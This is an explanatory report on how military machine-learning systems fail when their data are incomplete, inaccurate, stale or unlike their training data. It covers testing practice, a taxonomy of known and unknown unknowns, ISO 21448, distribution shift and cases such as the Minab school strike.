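# Anticipating and mitigating known unknown data failures in military machine learning before deployment

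## How military machine learning depends on data and is tested before use

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of having developers write them. Armed forces use it for tasks such as finding vehicles in drone video and sorting intelligence for staff officers. Because the rules come from data, the software can produce wrong output even when every component works as designed. These data failures can occur when the data is missing, degraded, false, or unlike what the system encounters in the field. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes such failures as both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. People can be sure that some will occur, but they can't predict which ones or when.

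### Learning from labelled examples

A programmer who wrote software by hand to pick out military vehicles in a small drone's video would have to describe what a tank looks like from every side, at every distance, and half hidden behind a barn. Supervised learning, the usual method for such a task, uses labeled examples instead. People collect images and label each one ("tank", "truck", "no vehicle"). The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of them, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). A computer feeds an image through the formula, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection until the results stop improving.

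Training produces a long list of numbers that no one wrote, and a person can't tell what most of them mean by reading them. Developers usually don't know beforehand which regularities in the images the learned rule will depend on. It might depend on the outline of a turret or, if most of the tank pictures happen to show snow, partly on the snow.

Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent of the images as test data and leave them untouched until the end of development. They divide the rest into training data, from which the model learns, and validation data, which they use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They split the data because a model with so many parameters can fit its training images very closely without learning anything that carries over to new ones. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs later-stage testing, adds an independent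 test set that the developers never see.

### What the scores measure

Suppose the drone's test set holds 1,000 frames, 50 of them with a tank. The program flags 60 frames, and 40 of those contain a tank. It has therefore made 10 missed detections (tanks it did not flag) and 20 false alarms (flags with no tank). Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 97 percent, because it was also right about 930 empty frames. But a program that answered "no tank" every time would score 95 percent, so testers also measure recall and precision. Recall is the share of real tanks that the program found, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flags that were right, here 40 of 60, or 67 percent.

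Precision depends on how common tanks are as well as on the model. If the same program is used over a quieter district, where 5 frames in 1,000 contain a tank, and its error rates stay the same, it will find 4 of the 5 and raise about 21 false alarms, so roughly five in six of its flags will be wrong.

For each flag, the program outputs a number, often between 0 and 1, called its confidence. Developers choose how high the confidence must be for a flag to count. If they lower this threshold, the drone misses fewer tanks but raises more false alarms, and which error is worse depends on the mission. A confidence of 0.9 means a nine-in-ten chance of being right only if someone has checked that flags at 0.9 are right nine times in ten, and that check holds only for data like those used in it. Operators will naturally read 0.9 as nine chances in ten even if no one has checked.

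### When the field differs from the test

Operational data are whatever the drone's camera delivers in use, unselected and unlabelled. Kostopoulos (2019), in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, points out that an algorithm needs data both for training and for making decisions. A test on held-back images shows how well the algorithm will make decisions in use only to the extent that the training and operational data resemble each other.

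The data used to train and test a model often differ from the data it is given in use. This difference is called distribution shift, and statisticians divide it into several formal types. Suppose developers collect all their images on summer flights over farmland, using one type of camera, and set aside a random fifth for testing. A score of 95 percent on that fifth shows that the model works well on new images of summer farmland. It is almost no evidence of how well the model handles snow or camouflage nets, because the test images came from the same flights as the training images.

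The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written by a committee of scientific advisers to the US Air Force, gives everyday examples of how a model's inputs can differ from its training data: the training images include none from below-freezing weather, dirt gets on a sensor, landscapes in satellite pictures slowly change, or a sensor's software is updated. The committee adds that models cannot reliably detect when an input lies outside the range of their training data. The drone's program will still produce a label and a confidence score when shown a snow-covered tractor.

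The effect was large in an Air Force experiment that Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson described in the 2021 Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. A target recogniser trained on one sensor's angled views of a single surface-to-surface missile was given data from a different sensor, which was searching for several missiles from nearly overhead. It was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which change caused the drop in accuracy. It does show that confidence can stay high when accuracy falls sharply, which would mislead an operator who has only the confidence to go by.

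Figures for Maven, the Pentagon's best-known targeting software, show a similar problem. Air Force Times reported in 2026, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures predate the current software, and accuracy may well have risen since. The drop in bad conditions matters for testing because a test set made up mostly of clear days would have hidden it.

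The obvious remedy is to test on data closer to field conditions, but such data can be hard to collect, and there is no settled way to tell when it is close enough. Militaries have a great deal of imagery of some kinds and very little of others. A developer of driverless cars can photograph pedestrians far more easily than an air force can photograph Chinese or Russian missile launchers. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, results from a test set that is too similar to the training data will not apply to other conditions the model will encounter, while a test set that is too different may make the model fail without testers learning anything useful. Measures for comparing a dataset with the expected operating environment are, in the guidebook's words, "generally lacking", so for now testers have to rely on expert judgement.

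### On board and at headquarters

The drone is an example of the first of two kinds of system discussed here, in which a model runs on board a weapon or vehicle and works mainly from that platform's own sensors. Ukraine's forces use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. The software compares the terrain below with uploaded maps so the aircraft can find its position without satellite signals. It recognises equipment and personnel, and can lock on to a target and keep flying towards it after jamming has cut the link to the operator. A human operator makes the final decision to engage, but nobody can correct a mistaken lock once the link is gone.

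Developers have trained models for these systems on 5 million annotated battlefield frames, a collection that few other armies could match. The ministry reports that its platform detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in video streams. This figure measures recall and is hard to judge without the false-alarm rate, which the ministry does not give. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. The two figures describe different systems and perhaps different sets of targets, so they need not conflict. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, however, describes an industry that prefers small models trained on small datasets, partly for speed. Smaller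 datasets probably leave out more of what a model will encounter on the battlefield.

The other kind, decision-support systems, is used by staff officers at headquarters. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes these systems as software that takes in data of all kinds, organises it into a shared store of knowledge, generates information suited to each user, and automates some of the steps in carrying out a decision. Maven is the leading American example. Using it, 20 people in an Army corps did the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Maven merges satellite images, drone video, radar and signals intelligence, and has used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets.

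Much of the data such a system takes in is typed by people rather than collected by sensors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Army's reports on ammunition stocks have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and that planners of air strikes have kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides that different commands struggle to keep consistent. Even a recognition model with a perfect test score would not correct an outdated database entry. On 28 February 2026, a US missile struck a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. According to preliminary findings that sources briefed on them described to CNN, US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had helped to identify the target, and they were still waiting for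 an official explanation when Air Force Times covered the strike that spring.

A system can also leave out something that matters even when its records are correct. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, software drew up attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025), but some of the plans would not have worked. The general who described the trial said, for example, that a plan might assign a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud (TWZ, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

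### Two stages of testing

The US military tests a system in two stages before it enters service. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how this traditionally works for aircraft. In developmental testing, which accompanies design, engineers check components and then the whole system against the technical specifications in the contract. In operational testing, ordinary service members use the system in conditions as close as possible to combat, and an independent test agency judges whether it can accomplish its mission. A system enters service once it passes both stages. If it fails developmental testing, it returns to the designers, and if it fails operational testing, it returns to developmental testing.

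Developmental testers would measure the drone's missed detections on images held back from training and fly it over vehicles parked on a range. Operational testers would hand it to an infantry unit, jam the radio link, and let another unit hide the vehicles. In this second stage, under the Department of Defense manual, evaluators also consider how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves the conditions in which it is expected to perform.

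The committee concluded that this arrangement served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years, but that it was not designed for AI and fails when applied to AI.

Hardware testers never test every condition. They choose a set of points, such as several speeds and altitudes, and infer what happens in between. This works for aircraft because their behaviour generally changes smoothly, and physics predicts where it can change abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. For learned models, the Department of Defense guidebook explains, in most cases no theory can predict where such abrupt changes will occur. A small change in the input can produce a sudden large change in the output, and the regions of bad performance may be scattered through the whole range of conditions instead of lying at its edges. A drone that finds a tank from 100 metres and from 300 will probably find it from 200, but this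 is not guaranteed. Standard statistical test designs assume smoothness, so they tend to overestimate how predictable the model is. The guidebook advises testers to characterise average and worst-case performance separately, with different methods, and to expect to need test points that are more closely spaced and cover a wider range than usual.

Technology readiness levels, which defence agencies use to rate the maturity of new equipment from 1 to 9, have the same weakness. Browne and Bailey (2025) point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a model can reach level 7, which requires demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

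Retraining is the main remedy for distribution shift, but each retraining produces a model that nobody has yet tested, whereas an aircraft stays much the same after it passes its tests. Even training twice on identical data may produce two different models, and compressing a model to fit a drone's small chip may change its behaviour again. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's developmental test office, describes fixed configurations as "a thing of the past" and calls for assessment to continue after fielding.

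Language models make the problem worse. The Department of Defense manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, although decision-support systems now use such models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, in War on the Rocks, recounts that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The Pentagon still lacks some of the tools to test at that pace. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reported in March that the Defense Innovation Unit was looking for a common test rig that could assess new models continuously as they appear, including under simulated network failures and with human users.

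Testing a system after it is fielded also requires someone to monitor it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each involved in a different Pentagon AI project. The radio station KJZZ carried it in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was deployed. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

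## What makes a data failure a known unknown

Holland Michel argues that data failures are inevitable because battlefields are harsh and change quickly, and the people on them try to deceive one another, so some of the data that systems collect there will be poor or misleading. In the press release that UNIDIR (2021) issued with the study in May, Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Yet in August the institute advertised an online event, with Holland Michel as a speaker, on how the same data issues could be "anticipated and mitigated". Nobody can anticipate a wholly unforeseeable failure, so at least one of the words "unforeseeable" and "anticipated" must mean something narrower than it seems to.

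Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, come close to saying what. All autonomous systems fail, they write, and this may itself give people a basis for anticipating harm, even if they do not know when or how it will happen. They call this a paradox because it makes it hard to hold anyone to account. (Whether the law treats harm foreseen this loosely as foreseeable is a separate question.)

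A data failure can be very likely over many missions even though nobody can predict which mission it will affect. Suppose a drone has one chance in 1,000 of a data failure on each mission, and the missions are independent. The chance of at least one failure in 3,000 missions is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 percent. Insurers similarly know that some houses will catch fire, but not which ones. Data failures are harder to deal with than house fires because usually nobody knows the probability of failure either.

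### Five levels of description

People can foresee a failure at one level of detail but not at another. Suppose an army is about to use the tank-finding drone in a battle where vehicles will burn. Its testers can name the category of failure in advance, which is that smoke will hide parts of the targets, but not the instance, meaning the particular data that cause a mistake and the mistake that results. The drone might miss a tank behind thin smoke or take a dark plume for a tank. The testers know something about the timing, since smoke will be thickest once the fighting starts. The consequence depends on who uses the output. A missed tank may kill the infantry ahead of it, while a false detection may only waste a munition, or may kill a civilian if the drone has mistaken a farmer's truck for a tank.

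The rate depends on how often the condition occurs and how often the drone fails when it does. If smoke covers 30 percent of the flying time and the drone misses 40 percent of the tanks it flies over in smoke, then smoke will cause it to miss about 12 percent of all tanks, assuming it meets tanks equally often in smoke and in clear air. An army may know the first number from earlier battles but have almost no idea of the second. If the second could be anything from 5 to 90 percent, the share of all tanks missed because of smoke could be from 1.5 to 27 percent.

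A known unknown is a failure whose category people have foreseen but whose instance, timing or rate they have not. Knowing the category is enough to act on. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building systems around machine learning, says that although it is often difficult to anticipate a model's specific mistakes, designers can still plan for what happens when it makes one.

A category of data failure should count as known only if it is narrow enough for someone to act on before fielding. For example, a tester can build a test that provokes the failure, or a commander can forbid using the system in those conditions. Without this limit, "the data will be wrong somehow" would count as a category and make every data failure a known unknown. "Smoke over the target" is narrow enough. The data issues that Spazian and colleagues list as most common, such as incomplete data and low-quality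 data, are too broad as they stand, but testers can look for narrower categories within them.

### Unknown unknowns, random errors and known defects

Failures differ in how much people know about them beforehand:

| | Category | Instance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known defect | Known | Known and repeatable | Known or easy to measure |
| Ordinary random error | Known | No identifiable trigger | Known, if use resembles the test |
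| Known unknown | Known | Usually unknown | Usually unknown |
| Unknown unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The vocabulary is older than military machine learning. Sarewitz (2020) recalls in *Editor's Journal* that US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld used it in 2002, when discussing whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, to separate the things "we know we do not know" from "the ones we don't know we don't know". Smithson's *How can we know unknown unknowns?* traces a similar scheme to a 1993 paper by the philosopher Ann Kerwin, which also includes unknown knowns.

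An unknown unknown is a category of failure that nobody has listed. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes how researchers got an object-recognition program to mistake an apple for an iPod by sticking a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Before anyone had tried this, few testers would have thought to list "objects with misleading words on them". Testers can now list that category, which makes a bomb labelled "soccer ball" a known unknown.

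"Known" always means known to someone at some time, and that person may not be the tester. *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects* (Browning, 2019) argues that many so-called unknown unknowns were knowable in advance. Investigators of space shuttle disasters and train derailments often find that someone on the project knew the crucial fact, but nobody passed it on.

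*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) sorts self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into four types. In half of them, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, possibly after the car had braked for an obstacle that wasn't there. Another 33 percent followed from other people's unexpected actions. Missed detections caused 10 percent and bad plans 7 percent, and developers had anticipated only these two types in design. The figure for phantom obstacles is probably too high, since Cummings infers them from rear-end collisions, which also make up around 30 percent of human drivers' crashes. Even so, most crashes involved types of failure that the designers had not planned for. But Cummings also notes that researchers have long known that these cars can detect obstacles that do not exist, so this type of failure was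 known even though the designs did not account for it.

Ordinary random error is easy to confuse with a known unknown, because in both cases nobody can say which answer will be wrong. Suppose each of ten drones misses one tank in five for no identifiable reason, and the misses are independent. The chance that all ten miss the same tank is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the drones instead find every tank in clear air and none in smoke, and smoke covers the valley one day in five, all ten miss every tank on the smoky days. Recall over the season is 80 percent in both cases, so a tester who has only that average can't tell them apart. Sending more drones makes up for random misses but doesn't help in smoke.

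A known defect is a failure that someone has found, can reproduce and can warn users about. If testing showed that a targeting camera might mistake trees for civilians, Popular Science explains, soldiers would know to look out for it. If an infrared sensor mistook the heat of several radiators for people, and this had never come up in testing, they would have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting. This failure is a known unknown if the testers had listed warm objects that resemble people but never tried radiators. It is an unknown unknown if nobody had thought about such objects. The soldiers are equally unprepared in both cases, but in the first the testers knew what kind of object to test.

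### The four areas of ISO 21448

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) has a standard for this problem in road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken, while a separate series, ISO 26262, covers electronic faults. For example, an automatic emergency brake might mistake a road sign for a car ahead and stop the vehicle on a motorway, even though the brake is working as built. ISO calls the brake's weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstances that expose it a triggering condition. For the drone, the insufficiency might be a reliance on seeing a tank's tracks, and the triggering condition would be smoke close to the ground.

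The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. Area 1 contains the known scenarios that are not hazardous, Area 2 the known hazardous ones, Area 3 the unknown hazardous ones, and Area 4 the unknown ones that are not hazardous. Testing is meant to shrink Areas 2 and 3.

In Area 2, developers run the scenarios they know about, estimate the risk, and change the vehicle until the risk is acceptable. They might improve a sensor, restrict when the function can operate, or hand control back to the driver. In Area 3, they search for hazardous scenarios by driving for long periods on real roads or by varying the details of scenarios systematically or at random. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian-braking system, explains that a hazardous scenario moves into Area 2 once it is found. Area 2 may therefore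 grow for a while as Area 3 shrinks. Nobody can list the scenarios left in Area 3, so developers must show statistically that the risk from them is low enough.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the size of an area measures the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. For example, Area 3 might contain one scenario that occurs every 10,000 kilometres and 1,000 others that each occur every 100 million kilometres, all equally harmful. Fixing the common one removes about 91 percent of the risk, though Area 3 stays almost as large as before. But if there are 100,000 of the rare scenarios, together they occur ten times as often as the common one, and fixing the common one removes only about 9 percent of the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with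 a heavy tail of this kind, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost more than anyone can afford.

Developers also lack a way to tell which situation they are in. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of the research, notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but provides no way to measure the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. The boundary between the areas is somewhat loose because it depends on the term "hazardous behaviour", which neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023).

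Area 3 contains both known unknowns and unknown unknowns, so known unknowns cannot be equated with Area 2. This is because the areas classify individual scenarios, whereas a failure is a known unknown if testers know its category. A smoke scenario that nobody has tried yet belongs in Area 3 even if smoke has been on the testers' list from the start. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) likewise classifies inputs outside the training distribution as "unsafe-unknown", though engineers can foresee many of them. Testers can look for the known unknowns in Area 3 by working through a list, but they will find the unknown unknowns only through luck or long exposure.

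### What war changes

The ISO standard excludes cybersecurity threats, and its definition of misuse leaves out use intended to cause harm. It covers road users who make foreseeable mistakes but hardly addresses people who arrange a scene to defeat the sensors. This gap matters most when estimating how often a scenario will occur. In war, unlike on a road, the chance of meeting an unusual scenario depends on whether the system fails in it. An enemy who learns that a certain net hides tanks from a drone will put that net on every tank, and a scenario that testers had rightly called rare will become the usual one.

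Armies also have less data in which to look for failures. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that representative knowledge of traffic has to come from customers' own cars, which are on the road every day. Weapons have no equivalent source of data in peacetime. In *Validating the Probability of Raid Annihilation Testbed Using a Statistical Approach*, Thomas and Dickinson (2015) explain that live weapons tests are usually expensive and few, which leaves gaps in knowledge of performance. They had a few live results to compare with potentially hundreds from a simulation. Ukraine, with its millions of labelled frames, is a partial exception, though its data come from one war against one enemy.

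Finally, a car in difficulty can often pull over, whereas a munition in flight has no safe way to stop. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that safety requirements should cover an acceptably safe response when something unforeseen forces a vehicle out of the conditions it was designed for. Enemy jammers deliberately force drones out of the conditions they were designed for.

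### Three invented cases

Suppose developers train a vehicle recogniser only on desert images, and an army then takes it north for the winter. The effect of snow is a known unknown. Anyone can see that the training images contain no snow, and forecasters can predict when it will fall, but nobody knows which vehicles the recogniser will miss or how many. If testers first fly it over snow and find that it reliably misses white-topped trucks, that failure becomes a known defect. The recogniser might also flag the tracks that vehicles leave in fresh snow. This failure would be an unknown unknown for testers who had listed only "snow on vehicles" and tested parked trucks, because their tests would not have provoked it. If they had listed "snow in the scene", their tests probably would have.

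Suppose testers expect fog and fly a drone in it at midday, where it does well. At dawn, sunlight scatters through the fog into the camera, and the drone detects vehicles in an empty field. Listing fog was not enough to foresee this failure, because no amount of testing in midday fog would have revealed it. The failure is a known unknown if the testers had also listed sun angle but failed to combine the two. If they had never considered the sun, it is an unknown unknown to them, though they could have known about it, since Cummings mentions low sun as a possible cause of the phantom obstacles that self-driving cars detect.

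Testers often miss combinations of conditions, such as fog with a low sun. According to Chance's *Informing the Warfighter*, an article on statistics in defence testing, past test strategies typically could not estimate how conditions interact. A combination may also be more common than it would be if its conditions were independent. If fog is present for 5 percent of flying hours and a low sun for 10 percent, independence would put them together in 0.5 percent of hours. But fog often forms around dawn, and if half the foggy hours have a low sun, the true figure is 2.5 percent.

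A sensor fault can resemble a real object. If a few pixels in a drone's infrared camera get stuck at "hot", the recogniser reports a parked vehicle wherever the drone looks. The recogniser received bad data, but this is not a data failure because the cause is broken hardware. If dust or ice on the lens produces the same image, it is a data failure because the camera is working as designed. It is also a known unknown, since testers routinely list dirty sensors. ISO also has trouble separating hardware faults from data failures, because it leaves hardware faults to ISO 26262 but its definition of a scene can include failed parts of the system.

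The distinction matters for estimating how often a failure occurs. A manufacturer can run a hundred cameras on a bench until their pixels fail, but measuring how often dust settles on a lens requires flights in the field. The distinction matters much less for testing the recogniser, which receives the same numbers either way, and testers should include both kinds of failure. Failures with unknown causes, such as the phantom obstacles on the roads, cannot yet be classified as either kind.

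## The kinds of data failure that can be named in advance

"Bad data" is too broad a category to be much use to testers. According to Holland Michel, the data that an autonomous system collects must be complete, relevant, accurate, and aligned with the data on which developers built and tested the system. Data can lack any one of these properties, so there are four forms of data failure, each with several possible causes. Distinguishing form from cause helps because the form determines what a tester should feed to the model, while the cause determines how often the failure will happen and who could prevent it.

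### Incomplete, irrelevant, inaccurate and misaligned data

Data are incomplete when information the system needs has not reached it, as when smoke covers half a tank or a battalion sends no ammunition report. Software often hides such gaps. A program that adds up ammunition may count a missing report as zero or reuse last week's figure, and either way the staff officer sees an ordinary number. Gaps also tend to fall where the data matter most. If ten villages normally report on the fighting and the two under shellfire send nothing, the average of the other eight will make the area look calmer than it is. Holland Michel told Popular Science that even a weapon meant to attack only machines might hit people if its data about a building were incomplete.

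Hospitals have the same problem. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed*, discusses a program for predicting sepsis that missed about two-thirds of cases at Michigan Medicine. Santoro attributes the misses to patient records in which staff had entered key values late or in fields the program could not read.

Data are irrelevant when they are true but do not help answer the question. Just Security's *Biases in Military AI* gives the example of a system that marks every aircraft flying faster than 300 knots as a threat. The speed readings may be perfect, but airliners also fly faster than that, so speed is a poor guide to hostility where civil and military aircraft share the sky. Another system might treat digging beside a road at night as a sign of bomb-laying, although in some countries road crews work at night because it is cooler. Inspecting the data will not reveal this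 kind of failure because the data are correct, so someone who knows the place has to question the assumption that they indicate a threat.

Inaccurate data contain wrong values. Popular Science describes a hypothetical gun whose software misjudges a distance, moving the crosshair from the front of a tank to a piece of playground equipment. Even a speck of dust on a sensor might, in certain light, lead an algorithm to mistake a civilian object for a military one, according to Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes*.

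Stale data are a kind of inaccurate data that people easily overlook, because each entry was correct when entered and still has the proper format and a plausible value. Planners can roughly estimate how fast such errors build up. If one in every 1,000 sites on a target list passes from military to civilian use each year, and nobody updates the list for seven years, about 0.7 percent of the entries (1 − 0.999^7) will be wrong. An army that attacked 1,000 of the listed sites in a day would then hit seven civilian ones on average, even though most organisations would consider the list very accurate.

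Misaligned data differs from the data on which developers built and tested the system, though it may be complete, relevant and accurate. Popular Science suggests that a camera trained in the desert glare of White Sands Missile Range might misread a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. Alignment is a relation between two datasets, so nobody can judge it from field data alone. For example, a snowy image is misaligned for a model trained in the desert but not for one trained in Norway.

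One condition can cause several forms of failure. Fog makes images incomplete because it hides things, such as part of a tank, and misaligned if the training images were all clear. Developers can fix the misalignment by training on foggy images, but the images will still be incomplete.

### Crossing form with cause

Most causes of these data failures fall under nature, wear, neglect or an enemy. Wear here means ageing that leaves a component within its specification, since a component that has failed outright counts as broken hardware.

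| | Nature | Wear | Neglect | Enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Smoke hides half a tank | Scratches blur part of the lens | A unit files no ammunition report | A jammer blocks the satellite signal |
| Irrelevant | Wind turns a drone's camera towards empty fields | A loose mount lets the camera drift off the road | Staff load a map of the wrong district | Dummy radio traffic fills the intercepts |
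| Inaccurate | Hot air distorts a distance reading | A rangefinder slips slightly out of calibration | A database still lists a closed barracks | A false signal shifts a drone's position |
| Misaligned | Snow covers a region that the model knows only in summer | An ageing infrared sensor gives grainier images | A contractor changes the camera without retraining the model | Crews fit nets that the model has never met |

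One test can often cover several failures in the same row. If a drone loses its satellite position, the navigation software receives the same gap whether the cause is a cliff, a worn antenna, a forgotten update or a jammer, so a tester can switch the signal off and see how the software responds.

The columns matter when testers estimate how often the gap will occur. Weather records help them estimate the rate of gaps caused by nature, maintenance logs those caused by wear, and audits those caused by neglect. Gaps caused by an enemy have no such stable rate (a later section covers deception).

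### How distributions shift

Statisticians divide misalignment into formal types according to which of three probabilities changes between the test and the field. Call the input x (a video frame, say) and the correct label y ("tank"). Then p(x) is how often each kind of frame occurs, p(y) is how often each label is correct, and p(y | x) is the chance that a label is correct for a given frame. Some types are much harder to notice than others.

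In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. The mix of frames the drone records changes, but the correct label for any given frame stays the same. Suppose its program labels 95 percent of frames correctly in clear air and 60 percent in fog. On a test set where 10 percent of the frames are foggy, it will score 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 percent. In a valley where 70 percent are foggy, it will score 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5 percent.

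Testers can detect covariate shift without labels, because they only have to compare inputs. They might compare the contrast of frames from the field with that of the training frames. This can show that the inputs have changed, but not whether the change harms the model's performance. Frames from a camera with slightly warmer colours could look very different in the comparison and have no effect on the model's score.

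In *label shift*, how often each kind of object appears, p(y), changes, but how it looks, p(x | y), does not. For example, tanks become rarer but still look the same. This happened to the drone that moved to a quieter district, where 5 frames in 1,000 contained a tank instead of 50 and most of its flags were wrong.

Testers can often work out the new frequency of tanks without labeling the new frames. In the original test, the program found 80 percent of the tanks and wrongly flagged about 2.1 percent of the empty frames. If a share π of the new frames contain a tank, the program should flag 0.8π + 0.021(1 − π) of them. If it flags 25 frames in 1,000, then π ≈ 0.005, or five frames in 1,000, which is correct.

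This takes a lot of data, because chance alone moves the number of flags in 1,000 frames up or down by about five, enough to push the estimate anywhere from zero to about 12 tanks in 1,000. The method also assumes that the program's error rates have stayed the same, so fog would make the estimate wrong.

In *concept shift*, p(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. Suppose that in spring, 90 of every 100 covered pickup trucks on a road carry enemy ammunition. By autumn, the enemy has switched to vans, refugees are using the trucks, and only 10 in 100 carry ammunition. A program trained in spring flags every truck in both seasons, so the share of correct flags drops from 90 percent to 10 percent.

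If the trucks look the same and are as common as before, the images, the number of flags and the program's confidence all stay the same, so no check on the inputs can detect the shift. Somebody has to get fresh labels, for instance by searching some of the trucks. An army that took a rule about night-time digging from one country to another would have the same problem.

The field may also contain *a class never seen in training*. Suppose the drone's program was trained only on the labels "truck", "tank" and "no vehicle", and a combine harvester comes into view. Many models convert the raw score for each label into a share proportional to e raised to that score, so that the shares add up to 100 percent. If the harvester scores 4 for "truck", 1 for "tank" and 0.5 for "no vehicle", the shares are 92.6, 4.6 and 2.8 percent. The first figure means only that the model rated the harvester as much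 more like a truck than like a tank or an empty field, but an operator will probably read it as near certainty that the object is a truck.

Without labels, testers are more likely to detect a new class if it looks unlike the classes in the training data. A detector for unfamiliar inputs may catch a harvester, but it will probably miss an ambulance built on the body of an army truck.

### The Air Force's confident target recogniser

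Several of these shifts occurred together in the Air Force experiment that Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson described in December 2021. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed. The new angle and sensor were covariate shift, because the correct label for a missile is the same when it is seen from above or recorded by a different sensor. The larger number of missiles was probably label shift.

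An operator who took the program's 90 percent confidence literally would have expected about 10 errors in 100 answers but gotten about 75. Correcting for the number of missiles could not have fixed the problem, because the correction depends on error rates that no longer held. Checking the viewing angle could have caught the problem before the first wrong answer, without needing any labels.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. This seems fair, though it also means that people had used the program on data nobody had prepared it for. The figures are a general's spoken estimates, which Defense One reported without a sample size. They describe an experimental program from five years ago, so they can't be used to judge how accurate today's recognisers are.

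### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026 involved stale data. Such data can stay in a database for years after someone has noticed the error. The school building once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A playground and sports markings were also visible years before the attack.

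Much of what is known about the cause comes from people familiar with an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* relays Bloomberg's account of it. An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guard Corps facility. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the strike's coordinates were based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

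The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources described alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. They said officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. If this is right, somebody had foreseen this kind of failure and built a safeguard against it, but the safeguard failed because people could bypass it.

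Accounts differ over AI's role in the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said that the compound had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reviewers who noticed anything odd would normally have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti suggests that AI could have prevented the strike, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

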